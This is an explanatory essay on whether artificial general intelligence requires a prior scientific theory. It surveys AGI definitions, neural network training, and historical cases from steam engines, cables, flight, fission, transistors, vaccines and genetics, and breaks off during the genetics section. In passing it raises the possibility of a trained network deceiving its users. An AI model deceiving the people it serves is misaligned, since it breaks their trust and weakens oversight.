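# Whether artificial general intelligence needs a scientific theory first, and what that theory would contain

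## What it means to build the theory first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do or learn most intellectual tasks about as well as capable people can. Researchers disagree about whether building one first requires a scientific theory of intelligence, and about what that theory would have to contain.

By late 2026 AI systems do a good deal of work that used to need an expert. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that in three years OpenAI's models went from grade-school mathematics to solving the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. The solution took the models 88 hours. AI systems are less consistent at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at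 the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of people. The two best models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

No accepted theory explains either the successes or the gaps. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is on its way, but they also say that developers still train these systems with methods found largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in the daily work. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) complains more broadly, in *Without a theory of intelligence*, that nobody knows what the smallest thing that produces intelligence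 would be, how to measure intelligence, or what formula would yield more of it.

### What the term AGI covers

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Under the book's definition, which put more weight on learning, an AGI should be able to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created.

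Later definitions have continued in those two directions. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare what a system can do with what a well-educated adult can do. They divide cognition into ten abilities, weight them equally and add up the scores. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The computer scientist François Chollet instead focuses on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also prefers adaptation to performance, and defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not really general.

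These are different quantities, and the same machine can count as AGI by one and not by another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under the family based on task performance and failed under three others. The fifth family is based on whether AI has replaced human labour, and the evidence needed to judge that was missing. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight, but the exercise shows how two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

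### How a neural network is trained

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of layers of simple units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit combines the numbers it gets from the layer before and passes the result on. Every connection between units has a strength, which nobody sets by hand. These strengths are the network's parameters, also called weights. GPT-3, an early language model, had 175 billion of them.

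Training sets them. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and then lower it with a procedure called gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which controls the step size. A simple example is a network with one parameter that predicts a number by multiplying its input by θ. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, θ should be 3. If θ starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the loss (the squared error) is 16, and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves θ to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76, and the second moves θ to 2.28 and cuts the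 loss to about 2.07. More steps bring θ arbitrarily close to 3. Training a real network repeats this process over billions of parameters and an enormous number of examples.

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Its error, called the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece that came next. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Many recent models also write out steps of reasoning before a final answer. Compute is the usual word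 for the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model.

Developers can see everything that goes into training a neural network. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients: the network's architecture, the data, the task (in the form of a loss) and the learning rule. Developers can also record every parameter at every step, which is far more than a biologist can do with a brain. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of building a theory to complexity, because the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to follow across so many parameters, and nobody has found a simple description of the data. Developers can therefore know all four ingredients without knowing why they produce a system that can prove theorems.

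### Two orders of work

Building the theory first means explaining the principles of a thing before constructing it, rather than constructing it by trial and explaining it afterwards. Most projects mix the two. Kelly, who wants a theory of intelligence, expects engineers and theorists to develop it side by side, building things to understand them. So for any particular invention, it is more useful to ask what its makers already understood when it began to work.

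Foundational research seeks the general principles of a subject rather than a particular working device. It overlaps with what statisticians call basic research. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's handbook for research statistics, defines basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". That definition fits the theories proposed for AGI rather badly, since their proponents usually have an application in view. A better fit is "oriented" basic research, which *Basic research* (2021), a glossary entry from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, defines as work expected to supply a broad base of knowledge for solving problems already recognised or foreseen.

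Foundational research is not necessarily theory-first, because these categories classify research by its purpose, regardless of when it is done. A laboratory can do basic research on a machine that has worked for years, and much of the theoretical work on neural networks is of this kind.

### Having an attack

One argument for working on the foundations first starts from a remark by Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, Hamming advised scientists to work on important problems. However great a problem's consequences, he considered it important only if someone had a "reasonable attack" on it, meaning a line of work with a fair chance of making progress now. This definition excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Any of them would change the world, but Bell Labs was right to leave them alone because nobody knew how to begin. Hamming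 thought that great scientists keep ten or twenty big problems in mind, wait for an attack on one of them, and then drop everything else to pursue it.

Suppose there is no workable way to approach AGI until people understand certain other things, such as what learning is or how an agent should reason about a world larger than itself. By Hamming's standard, AGI would then not yet be an important problem, however much depends on it. The important problem would be whichever smaller one would, once solved, provide a way to approach AGI. Anyone who cared about AGI should work on that problem before trying to build AGI.

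The reasoning holds if there is no attack on the problem, but that assumption may be wrong. Training ever larger networks on more data with more compute may itself be an attack. A researcher may also fail to find an attack that exists. Thinking hard about a problem without finding one teaches the researcher something about the problem, though perhaps more about the methods they know.

Foundational problems also need attacks. "Explain intelligence" is at least as vague as "build an intelligent machine", and someone who cannot begin on the second may be no better placed to begin on the first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for foundational work, dealt with this difficulty by choosing problems for its technical agenda partly according to where it could find the most tractable questions. Hamming's rule is less useful in a field so young that most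 of the work is finding an attack.

### To build it, to predict it, to make it safe

Whether there is a way to attack the problem also depends on the goal. People who ask if AGI needs a theory may be asking about building AGI, predicting what it will do, or making it safe, and the answer may differ for each.

The claim that building an AGI needs a theory could mean that nobody can build one without a theory, or only that doing so wastes a great deal of time and money. Kelly's case is mostly about waste. With a theory, developers would know before a $100 million training run whether an approach was anywhere near the best possible. They could find out whether today's language models get 1% or 90% of what is physically possible from a chip. A single AGI built by trial and error would refute the claim that a theory is indispensable, but not the claim that working without one is wasteful.

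A developer can have a working system and still be unable to predict what it will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that new abilities sometimes appear without warning and that tests before release do not reliably show how a model will perform in the world. Measuring a system's abilities would not be enough to predict its behavior either. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks or how it deals with people. Their measure, a profile of ten cognitive faculties compared with those of a sample of adults, covers only what a system can do.

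The demand for theory is often strongest in discussions of safety. MIRI wants both confidence in a system and a formal understanding of why that confidence is justified. The worry is that good behaviour in every test so far is weak evidence of how the system will behave in situations its programmers never imagined. Kelly suspects that engineers may have to know what the inner representation of thinking should look like before they can give a machine values rather than rules. Simon and colleagues add that it is difficult for governments to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

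Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at another. A forecaster can predict a storm but cannot stop it. A locked door can hold a person whose behavior nobody can predict, so some kinds of safety may not require much prediction. Engineers have built capable systems without a theory, but this does not show that they can make them safe without one. Nor does the fact that nobody can predict these systems mean that trial and error must soon stop producing better ones.

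### Laws, mechanisms and definitions

The word "theory" is also used loosely. Sometimes people mean a law, a formula that predicts one measurable quantity from others. Ohm's law gives the current in a wire from the voltage and the resistance, and an electrician can use it without knowing what happens inside the metal. The closest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, which predicts a network's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it.

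A mechanism is an account of a thing's parts and the steps by which they produce its behaviour. For neural networks, there are two to look for: how training changes the parameters, and how the finished network gets from a question to an answer. Simon and colleagues compare studying the first to physics and studying the second to biology.

A definition specifies what to measure. It need not explain how the thing works, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave mechanisms out of theirs so that it can apply to any kind of machine. Kelly's list of unknowns includes all three kinds. How to quantify intelligence is a question of definition, a formula for getting more of it would be a law, and an explanation of how it works in brains or machines would be a mechanism. Kelly also allows that there may be no general theory to find. Researchers have long argued over this question, which some call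 the intelligibility of intelligence.

A law has to predict a particular quantity, so it depends on a definition of that quantity. Loss is exactly defined, so researchers can look for laws of loss. Intelligence has no agreed measure, so researchers have to pick one before they can look for a "law of intelligence", and a law for the ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues might look nothing like a law for Chollet's efficiency of learning. The choice of quantity also affects what a theory can be used for. A reliable law of loss could help a company decide how large a network to train, but it would not predict whether the network will deceive its users. A mechanism, or at least a law about some other quantity, seems more useful for that.

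Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Case histories from other sciences can show that an order of work is possible, but showing that it is usual requires counts of how often research has preceded invention. Surveys record what experts believe. Mathematics can show what an ideal agent would do and what no agent could do, under assumptions that real machines may not meet. Experiments on neural networks test proposed laws, and studies of the insides of networks and brains test proposed mechanisms. The history of AI is the most direct evidence about building it, but covers only the systems built so far.

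## Case histories from physics and engineering

People who argue about whether AGI needs a theory often bring up the steam engine or the battery, both of which worked long before anyone could explain them. Radio, the nuclear reactor and the transistor came from existing physics, while the aeroplane falls somewhere between the two groups.

### Steam engines and the theory of heat

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine required no theory of heat, but it depended on a fact that natural philosophers had established only in the 1640s, that air has weight and exerts pressure. James Watt saw that the engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after every stroke. His version, patented in 1769, condensed the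 steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot.

Around 1800 Richard Trevithick began to use steam at high pressure, and in the 1810s he and Arthur Woolf saved fuel by letting high-pressure steam expand as it pushed the piston. They worked in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. From 1811 the Cornish mine owners paid for monthly reports on each engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it lifted one foot for each bushel of coal. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, gives an average duty of about 17 million in 1798. The best engines passed 40 million in the 1810s and 80 million by the late 1820s. Comparing an average with a record exaggerates the improvement, but the engineer Thomas Wicksteed, who put a Cornish engine into a London waterworks in 1838, measured 91 million for it and 40 million for an engine of Watt's type. Nobody knew quite why the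 Cornish engines used so little coal, but anyone could read the reports and copy the best engines.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published the first general theory of heat engines in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. He credited the steam engine to Newcomen, Watt, Trevithick and other English engineers, and complained that attempts to improve it were "still directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether the improvements had a limit, and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam.

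Carnot's argument starts with an engine that does work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. An ideal engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose a better engine could get more work out of the same heat between the same two temperatures. Part of its work could drive the ideal engine in reverse and return all the heat to the hot body, and the rest of the work would be left over. Since that would be perpetual motion, there can be no better engine. The maximum work from a given amount of heat therefore depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance is in the cylinder.

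Carnot did not know the formula for this maximum, and wrongly took heat to be a fluid that passes through the engine without being used up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected the theory around 1850. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains, Clausius used Carnot's principle to define entropy, which for heat flowing at a steady temperature is the heat divided by the temperature. If an engine takes in heat Q_hot and gives off heat Q_cold, its work is Q_hot − Q_cold. Total entropy cannot fall, so Q_cold/T_cold must be at least as large as Q_hot/T_hot. The largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is then

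η_max = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. With a condenser at 303 K (30 °C) and a boiler at 373 K, the boiling point of water at ordinary pressure, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or 19%. With the boiler at 473 K it is 36%. Water boils at 473 K only under about 15 atmospheres of pressure, which is why high pressure is worth the trouble.

Kelly claims that the lack of a theory of heat "hobbled" steam engines for decades. In Kelly's account, engineers wasted years on inefficient machines until they learned that power comes from a difference in temperature, which showed them which hardware problems were worth solving, such as building high-pressure equipment. The dates don't support that example, because Trevithick had high-pressure engines running some twenty years before Carnot published the temperature principle.

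The years after the book fit Kelly's claim better. Most British manufacturers outside Cornwall stayed with low pressure until the late 1840s, and some engineers did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, because the theory of heat as a fluid ruled it out. The best engines were already doing about twice that. A correct theory might have ended the argument sooner, though Palmer's mistake came from relying on a wrong one.

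Coal prices also explain some of the delay. French manufacturers had no accepted theory either, but they paid at least 28 shillings a ton for coal and took up Woolf's engine so quickly that about 300 were at work by 1824. In Britain, where coal was much cheaper, replacing a typical mill engine with a more efficient one in 1841 made sense only if coal cost more than about 6 or 7 shillings a ton. For a mill buying a new engine, the threshold was a little over 1 shilling, less than coal cost anywhere, so by then mills that bought a less efficient one were wasting money. The lack of a theory probably slowed the spread of good engines, but it did not stop engineers from making them several times better.

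Rudolf Diesel's engine is a much better example for Kelly. Diesel was a student in Munich in 1878 when Carl Linde told a class that steam engines turned only 6 to 10% of the available heat into work, and then explained Carnot's theorem. In *Die Entstehung des Dieselmotors* (1913), Diesel recalls writing a note in the margin to study whether the isotherm could be achieved in practice. The isotherm is an expansion at constant temperature, in which a gas turns all the heat it receives into work. After years of experiments with ammonia vapour, Diesel published a design in 1893 for an engine that would compress air until it was hot enough to burn fuel as the fuel entered.

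Diesel soon had to give up the constant temperature because further calculation showed that, in a real machine with friction, the maximum pressure mattered more than the maximum temperature. According to Jääskeläinen's *Early History of the Diesel Engine*, the first engine test failed in August 1893. A successful one took until February 1897. The engine then reached 26.2% efficiency, compared with about 10% for steam engines of the time. Later that year it reached 30%, twice the figure for petrol engines of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Diesel Engine at 120*. Diesel never attained the Carnot ideal, as Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* notes, but he had known from it how much room for improvement there was and roughly where to look. He thought that science could help in searching for an idea and testing it, but that the idea itself came by intuition.

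### Batteries, cables and radio

Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1800 and wrongly attributed its current to contact between two metals rather than to chemical reactions. The battery gave experimenters their first steady current, which led to further discoveries. Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that a current moves a compass needle, Georg Ohm published the law of resistance in 1827, and Michael Faraday found in 1831 how a moving magnet produces a current, the principle of the generator. Commercial telegraphs were running by the 1840s. James Clerk Maxwell did not present a single theory of electricity and magnetism until 1864.

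So inventors built the telegraph without Maxwell's theory, but they did have several reliable laws. How much even a partial theory could matter became clear when a company tried to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Hunt (2004), in *Lord Cable*, describes how telegraphers in the early 1850s noticed that sharp signals came out of undersea cables late and smeared together. Faraday traced the problem to capacitance, the cable's ability to store charge: an insulated wire in seawater has to fill with charge before a steady current can flow. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated the problem with Joseph Fourier's equation for heat moving along a rod. For a voltage V at distance x along the cable, the equation is

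∂²V/∂x² = r c ∂V/∂t

where r is the resistance and c the capacitance of each unit of length. The delay is proportional to the cable's total resistance times its total capacitance. For a cable of length L these are rL and cL, so the delay grows as rcL², with the square of the length. Thomson, in *On the theory of the electric telegraph*, a letter of October 1854, was already using the theory to estimate how thick the wires of long cables should be.

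The result was bad news for the Atlantic project. A 300-mile line under the Black Sea carried at most five words a minute. Thomson warned that an Atlantic cable of the same thickness, about six times as long, would be 36 times as slow, which works out at about one word every seven minutes. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* describes the dispute that followed. Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, measured a delay of 0.79 seconds through 498 miles of wire and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. The law of squares predicted about 3.3 seconds for the longer wire. Whitehouse called the law "a fiction of the schools", and the promoters, who had promised investors a working cable within a year, made him their electrician.

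Thomson replied that the full equation agreed with these measurements. The simple law of squares held only for certain ways of sending and detecting a signal, and Thomson withdrew the general claim that a cable six times as long would be 36 times as slow. Whitehouse had also made a mistake. His tests seemed to show that a thicker wire would not help, but he had joined three separately insulated wires in place of one thick one. These have a different capacitance, so his measurements, though careful, did not apply to the cable that the company would have to build.

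The company laid its cable in August 1858. According to PBS, the core weighed 107 pounds per nautical mile, although Thomson and the chief engineer, Charles Bright, had recommended 392. Whitehouse tried to force signals through with induction coils five feet long, which damaged the insulation, and the cable failed within a few weeks. The manufacturer had also made the cable in a hurry and crews had handled it roughly, so it is unclear whether a thicker core would have saved it. The company promised to build the next cable to scientific specifications. It used a thicker design and, after losing one cable in 1865, succeeded in 1866.

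Some of the improvement came from measurement rather than from the equation. In 1857 Thomson found that copper from one supplier conducted nearly twice as well as copper from another, although almost everyone had assumed that all copper conducted equally well. He also invented a galvanometer, an instrument for detecting currents, that was sensitive enough to pick up the faint signals from a long cable. Theory was especially valuable here because trials were expensive. Nobody could lay fifty Atlantic cables to find the best thickness, whereas a Cornish engineer could alter an engine and see the effect in the next month's report.

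With radio, the theory came first. Maxwell's equations implied that electrical disturbances could travel through empty space as waves, at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz set out to test the theory, and produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s. Guglielmo Marconi was sending messages with them by the mid-1890s. David Hughes, an inventor of telegraph equipment, had detected radio waves by accident in 1879, when he found that a telephone receiver clicked in response to sparks hundreds of yards away. When Hughes demonstrated this, the physicist George Stokes attributed it to ordinary magnetic induction, and Hughes did not publish. With no theory to explain the clicks, nobody followed them up.

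Radio theory also left some questions to experiment. Radio waves travel in straight lines, so there was good reason to doubt that they could follow the Earth's curve to America. Marconi tried it in 1901 and reported a signal. The next year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside each proposed that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere was bending the waves back down.

### Wings

Theory was little help to anyone who wanted to fly in 1900. A formula that people had derived from Newton's mechanics made the lift on a nearly flat wing far too small for practical flight, and the standard mathematics of ideal fluids predicted that a body moving steadily through the air would meet no resistance at all. Wilbur and Orville Wright relied on a rule that came from experiment:

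L = k S V² C

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the speed in miles per hour, and C a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant k relates the wind's speed to its pressure. Handbooks listed it as 0.005, a figure associated with the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The Wrights took C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer.

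The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Working back from their own flights, they concluded that the air-pressure coefficient k was about 0.0033, not the accepted 0.005. For a wing of 300 square feet in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with a lift coefficient C of 0.5, the old value predicts 300 pounds of lift and the new one 198. That accounts for part of the shortfall. To find the rest, they built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long in the autumn of 1901 and tested as many as 200 small model wings in it. Their balance compared each model with flat plates in the same wind, so they could measure C without knowing k. Lilienthal's table of lift coefficients was fairly accurate for his wing, but the Wrights had been applying it to wings of another shape. The tests also showed that long, narrow wings gave more lift for their drag than short, wide ones.

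The Wright brothers' 1902 glider, with longer and narrower wings, flew well. They then treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle and designed one from the same lift tables. In December 1903 they flew with an engine. They did this using laws of lift, without knowing the mechanism that produces it.

At about the same time, theorists elsewhere were working out how wings produce lift. Martin Kutta in Germany, in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia, in 1906, connected lift to circulation, a measure of how strongly the air flows around the wing on top of its general motion past it. The lift per unit of wingspan is the air density times the speed times the circulation. In 1918 Ludwig Prandtl extended this to wings of finite length. Air spills around the tips and leaves a trail of vortices, and creating them takes energy, which adds drag. At a given lift and speed, this drag is inversely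 proportional to the square of the span, which explains what the Wrights had seen in their wind tunnel. Designers could now compare wing shapes by calculation before building them. They still used wind tunnels, because the theory did not cover everything a real wing does.

### The chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after James Chadwick discovered the neutron. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reactions would multiply and release enormous energy. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that behaved this way.

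Physicists did not expect uranium nuclei to split. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified barium among the products in December 1938, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was breaking in two. By the following spring, teams in Paris and New York had found that each split releases more than one neutron on average, which a chain reaction requires. The physics therefore came before anyone built a reactor or bomb, but the decisive part of it came from an unexpected experimental result.

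A reactor's chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. N neutrons become N × kⁿ after n generations. Over a hundred generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about six if k is 0.95 and grow to about 131,000 if k is 1.05. A device with k just below 1 is useless as a power source, so someone stacking up uranium without knowing about k would have seen nothing worth improving.

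Fermi's team knew what to measure. They built a series of uranium and graphite piles too small to sustain a reaction, and used the neutron counts to calculate what k would be in a larger one. This let them improve the design before any version worked as a reactor. They learned, for instance, that traces of boron in ordinary graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and had suppliers make a purer kind. German physicists measured graphite in 1941, judged it unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran in December 1942, at about half a watt.

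Physics also made the first run reasonably safe. Most neutrons appear at once, and if they all did, a k of 1.001 would nearly triple the power every second or so. But experimenters had found in 1939 that a fraction of one per cent appear seconds later. As long as k stays very close to 1, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so the power takes about a minute to nearly triple, which is slow enough for a person to push in a control rod. The same understanding let physicists build the reactor, predict its behaviour and control it.

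### The transistor

Radio hobbyists had been using semiconductors since the early 1900s. A thin wire touching a crystal of lead sulphide would pick up broadcasts, but only at certain spots, which the listener had to find by trial and error. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in the 1920s for a solid amplifier controlled by an electric field, but there is no good evidence that it ever worked.

Quantum mechanics explained why these crystals were so unreliable. In 1931 Alan Wilson described a semiconductor as a crystal in which a small energy gap separates electrons that cannot carry current from levels in which they could. Very few electrons cross the gap at room temperature, so tiny amounts of impurity greatly change the crystal's conductivity. In silicon, one suitable foreign atom for every 50 million silicon atoms raises the number of mobile charges about 100,000 times. An experimenter who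 did not know this would get results from natural crystals that seemed random. During the Second World War, laboratories working on radar detectors learned to make much purer silicon and germanium.

William Shockley at Bell Labs designed an amplifier on these principles in 1945. Calculations showed that it should work, but nobody could detect the effect. In 1946, John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the crystal's surface were shielding its interior from the electric field. While studying such surfaces in December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain found that two gold contacts placed very close together on germanium amplified a signal, by a different process from the one Shockley had planned. Shockley worked out the theory of another design, the junction transistor, in early 1948, and colleagues had made one by 1950. The physics came before the working devices. It did not provide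 full instructions for building them, but it gave the group a reason to continue after a failure and a way to diagnose what had gone wrong.

### The analogies that AI researchers draw

*The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) places AI "somewhere between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864", when people can build useful things with it but have no theory. Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines at MIT, does not think this means progress must stop. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), he calls the analogy a metaphor and points out that people invented motors and generators without knowing what electricity was. In an earlier interview with the writer John Pavlus, he put more weight on the theory that followed Volta's battery as what mattered for further progress.

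The comparison assumes that intelligence will eventually have a theory like Maxwell's. Poggio only partly shares this assumption. He expects something more like the principles of molecular biology, such as the copying of genetic information by the double helix, than a set of four equations. The comparison also leaves out the years leading up to Maxwell's theory, when electricity already had Ohm's law, Faraday's discoveries and Thomson's cable equation. If AI is at that stage, the next useful step may be to look for another law of limited scope.

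In an interview with the Poggio Lab, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts Poggio's comparison but usually prefers another, the steam engine before Ludwig Boltzmann. Boltzmann explained heat and entropy in the 1870s through the motion of molecules. Agüera y Arcas thinks theory is sometimes ahead of practice and sometimes behind it. He defends basic research partly because making networks larger has not by itself given them a proper long-term memory.

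Boltzmann is an odd choice of dividing point, though, because engineers had the limit 1 − T_cold/T_hot twenty years earlier, without any account of molecules, and Diesel used Carnot's theory. If the analogy holds, there might be a theory of AI's limits well before anyone understands its mechanism. Such a theory would answer Kelly's question about how close today's models come to what is physically possible. But it would first have to define AI's output, whereas Carnot could define an engine's output as a weight times the height the engine raised it, and the Cornish owners were already publishing such a number every month.

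### Why some devices waited for physics

The clearest difference between the two groups is whether a poor version of the device did anything. Newcomen's engine burned a great deal of coal but pumped water. The Wrights' disappointing glider flew a little, and they could measure how far it fell short. When a poor version works a little, people can vary it and keep what helps. An undersized pile of uranium gives no power, and a crystal with the wrong impurities gives results that no one can repeat. Hughes had a radio signal but could not get anyone to recognise it. In these cases people knew from physics that there was something to look for, and in the case of fission they also had a number that rose steadily while the device still did nothing.

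By this standard, building AI looks more like developing steam engines than like achieving fission. A weak language model still produces text, and developers can measure small reductions in its loss. The cost of a trial, however, favors having a theory first. A company that can afford only one very large training run is in roughly the position of the Atlantic Telegraph Company, because it has to predict the result from smaller tests. Whitehouse's tests show that such predictions can be wrong even when the measurements are good.

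Steam engineers learned about boiler safety largely from explosions. After one of Trevithick's boilers blew up at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several people, he added a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler ran dry. Engineers can learn this way if accidents are survivable and their causes can be identified afterwards. Fermi's team could not have learned to control a reactor this way in the middle of Chicago. Whether AI can be made safe by fixing each failure as it appears depends on which kind of accident it can cause, and the history of engines provides no evidence about that.

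These five cases are also poor evidence of what usually happens, because they are all famous successes. Historians rarely write about theories that never led to a device, or tinkerers who failed because they lacked a theory. Either list could easily be extended, the theory-first list with Turing, Kolmogorov and Shannon, and the build-first list with glass, steel and beer. The classification also depends on where each history begins. Newcomen's engine looks like applied science if its history starts with the discovery of air pressure, and the transistor looks like a refinement of a hobbyist's device if its history starts with the wire and lead sulphide crystal.

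## Case histories from biology and medicine

Many medical treatments, like the steam engine, were in use before anyone could explain why they worked. But a treatment found by trial and error may work for one disease and give no guidance on treating others.

### Vaccination before and after germ theory

In the eighteenth century, doctors protected people from smallpox by infecting them with material from a smallpox patient, which usually caused a milder case. Country people also believed that catching cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, prevented smallpox. According to *Two centuries of vaccination*, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty acted on this belief during an outbreak in 1774 by using a stocking needle to give his wife and two sons cowpox.

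Edward Jenner, a country doctor, tested the belief that cowpox protects people from smallpox. On 14 May 1796 he infected an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, with cowpox, and six weeks later tried to infect him with smallpox and failed. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* recounts that the Royal Society turned down Jenner's report, and that he had to wait two years for new cases of cowpox before he could repeat the experiment. He published the results himself in 1798.

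Jenner knew nothing about viruses. His method worked because the smallpox virus has a close relative that makes people only slightly ill, and infection with that relative protects against smallpox. As *Beyond the myths* points out, most current vaccines instead use a weakened or inactivated form of the microbe that causes the disease. Nobody knew of a mild relative of the microbes that cause rabies or anthrax, and Jenner's discovery did not show how to make a vaccine without one. Smallpox remained the only human disease with a vaccine for almost ninety years after his discovery.

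Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch then established that particular microbes cause particular diseases. Researchers could now try to prevent a disease by finding its microbe, growing it outside the body, weakening it and injecting it. Pasteur reported a vaccine for chicken cholera in 1880 and, in 1881, one for anthrax, whose bacterium Koch had studied. He speculated that the same approach would prevent every microbial disease once someone learned to culture the microbe. It was not that simple, as *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine* notes, but researchers now knew what to try next.

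Even with germ theory, Pasteur still had to rely heavily on trial and error to make vaccines. He weakened anthrax bacteria by growing them in warm air. *Humanized Mice for Live-Attenuated Vaccine Research* describes how he weakened rabies by drying the spinal cords of infected rabbits. He never saw the rabies virus, which was too small for his microscope, and he wrongly thought that people became immune because a first infection used up some nutrient the microbe needed. Knowing the cause of a disease was enough for him to extend vaccination to more diseases, even though he didn't know how the body defends itself.

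However, Jenner's approach was enough to eradicate smallpox, the one disease it suited. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that still used a live relative of the smallpox virus. One lucky method could also be enough for AGI if it is a single problem like smallpox, but developers would benefit much more from something like germ theory if every new ability needs its own method.

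### From peas to bacterial insulin

Genetic engineering is the clearest example in biology of a technology whose underlying discoveries had to come roughly in order. Nobody in 1860 could have set out to make bacteria produce a human protein, because scientists had not yet formulated several of the questions involved.

| Discovery | Question that researchers could then attack |
|---|---|
| Parents pass on traits as separate units (Mendel, 1866) | What do the units consist of? |
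| The units consist of DNA (Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, 1944) | How can DNA hold information, and how do cells copy it? |
| DNA is a double helix of paired bases (Watson and Crick, 1953) | How does the order of the bases specify a protein? |
| Three bases stand for one amino acid (the genetic code, 1961–1966) | What DNA would make a cell produce a chosen protein? |
| Enzymes can cut DNA at specific places and join the pieces (1967–1973) | Can bacteria make human insulin? |

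Gregor Mendel crossed peas from a round-seeded line with peas from a wrinkled line. All the offspring were round, but the next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, almost exactly three to one. Mendel supposed that each plant has two copies of a unit and passes on one at random, so that a quarter of the second generation (½ × ½) gets two wrinkled copies. If inheritance blended traits like paint, the wrinkles would have faded for good. Few people noticed his work until 1900. Biologists then traced the units, now called genes, to the chromosomes, which contain both protein and DNA.

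Most biologists expected genes to be made of protein. Proteins are built from twenty kinds of amino acid, while DNA has only four kinds of building block, which seemed too few to carry so much information (*Oswald Avery*). In 1928 Frederick Griffith found that something in dead, dangerous bacteria could make live, harmless ones dangerous. In 1944 Oswald Avery's team identified the substance as DNA, not protein, sugar or fat (Greenspan 2024, *Historical Highlight*).

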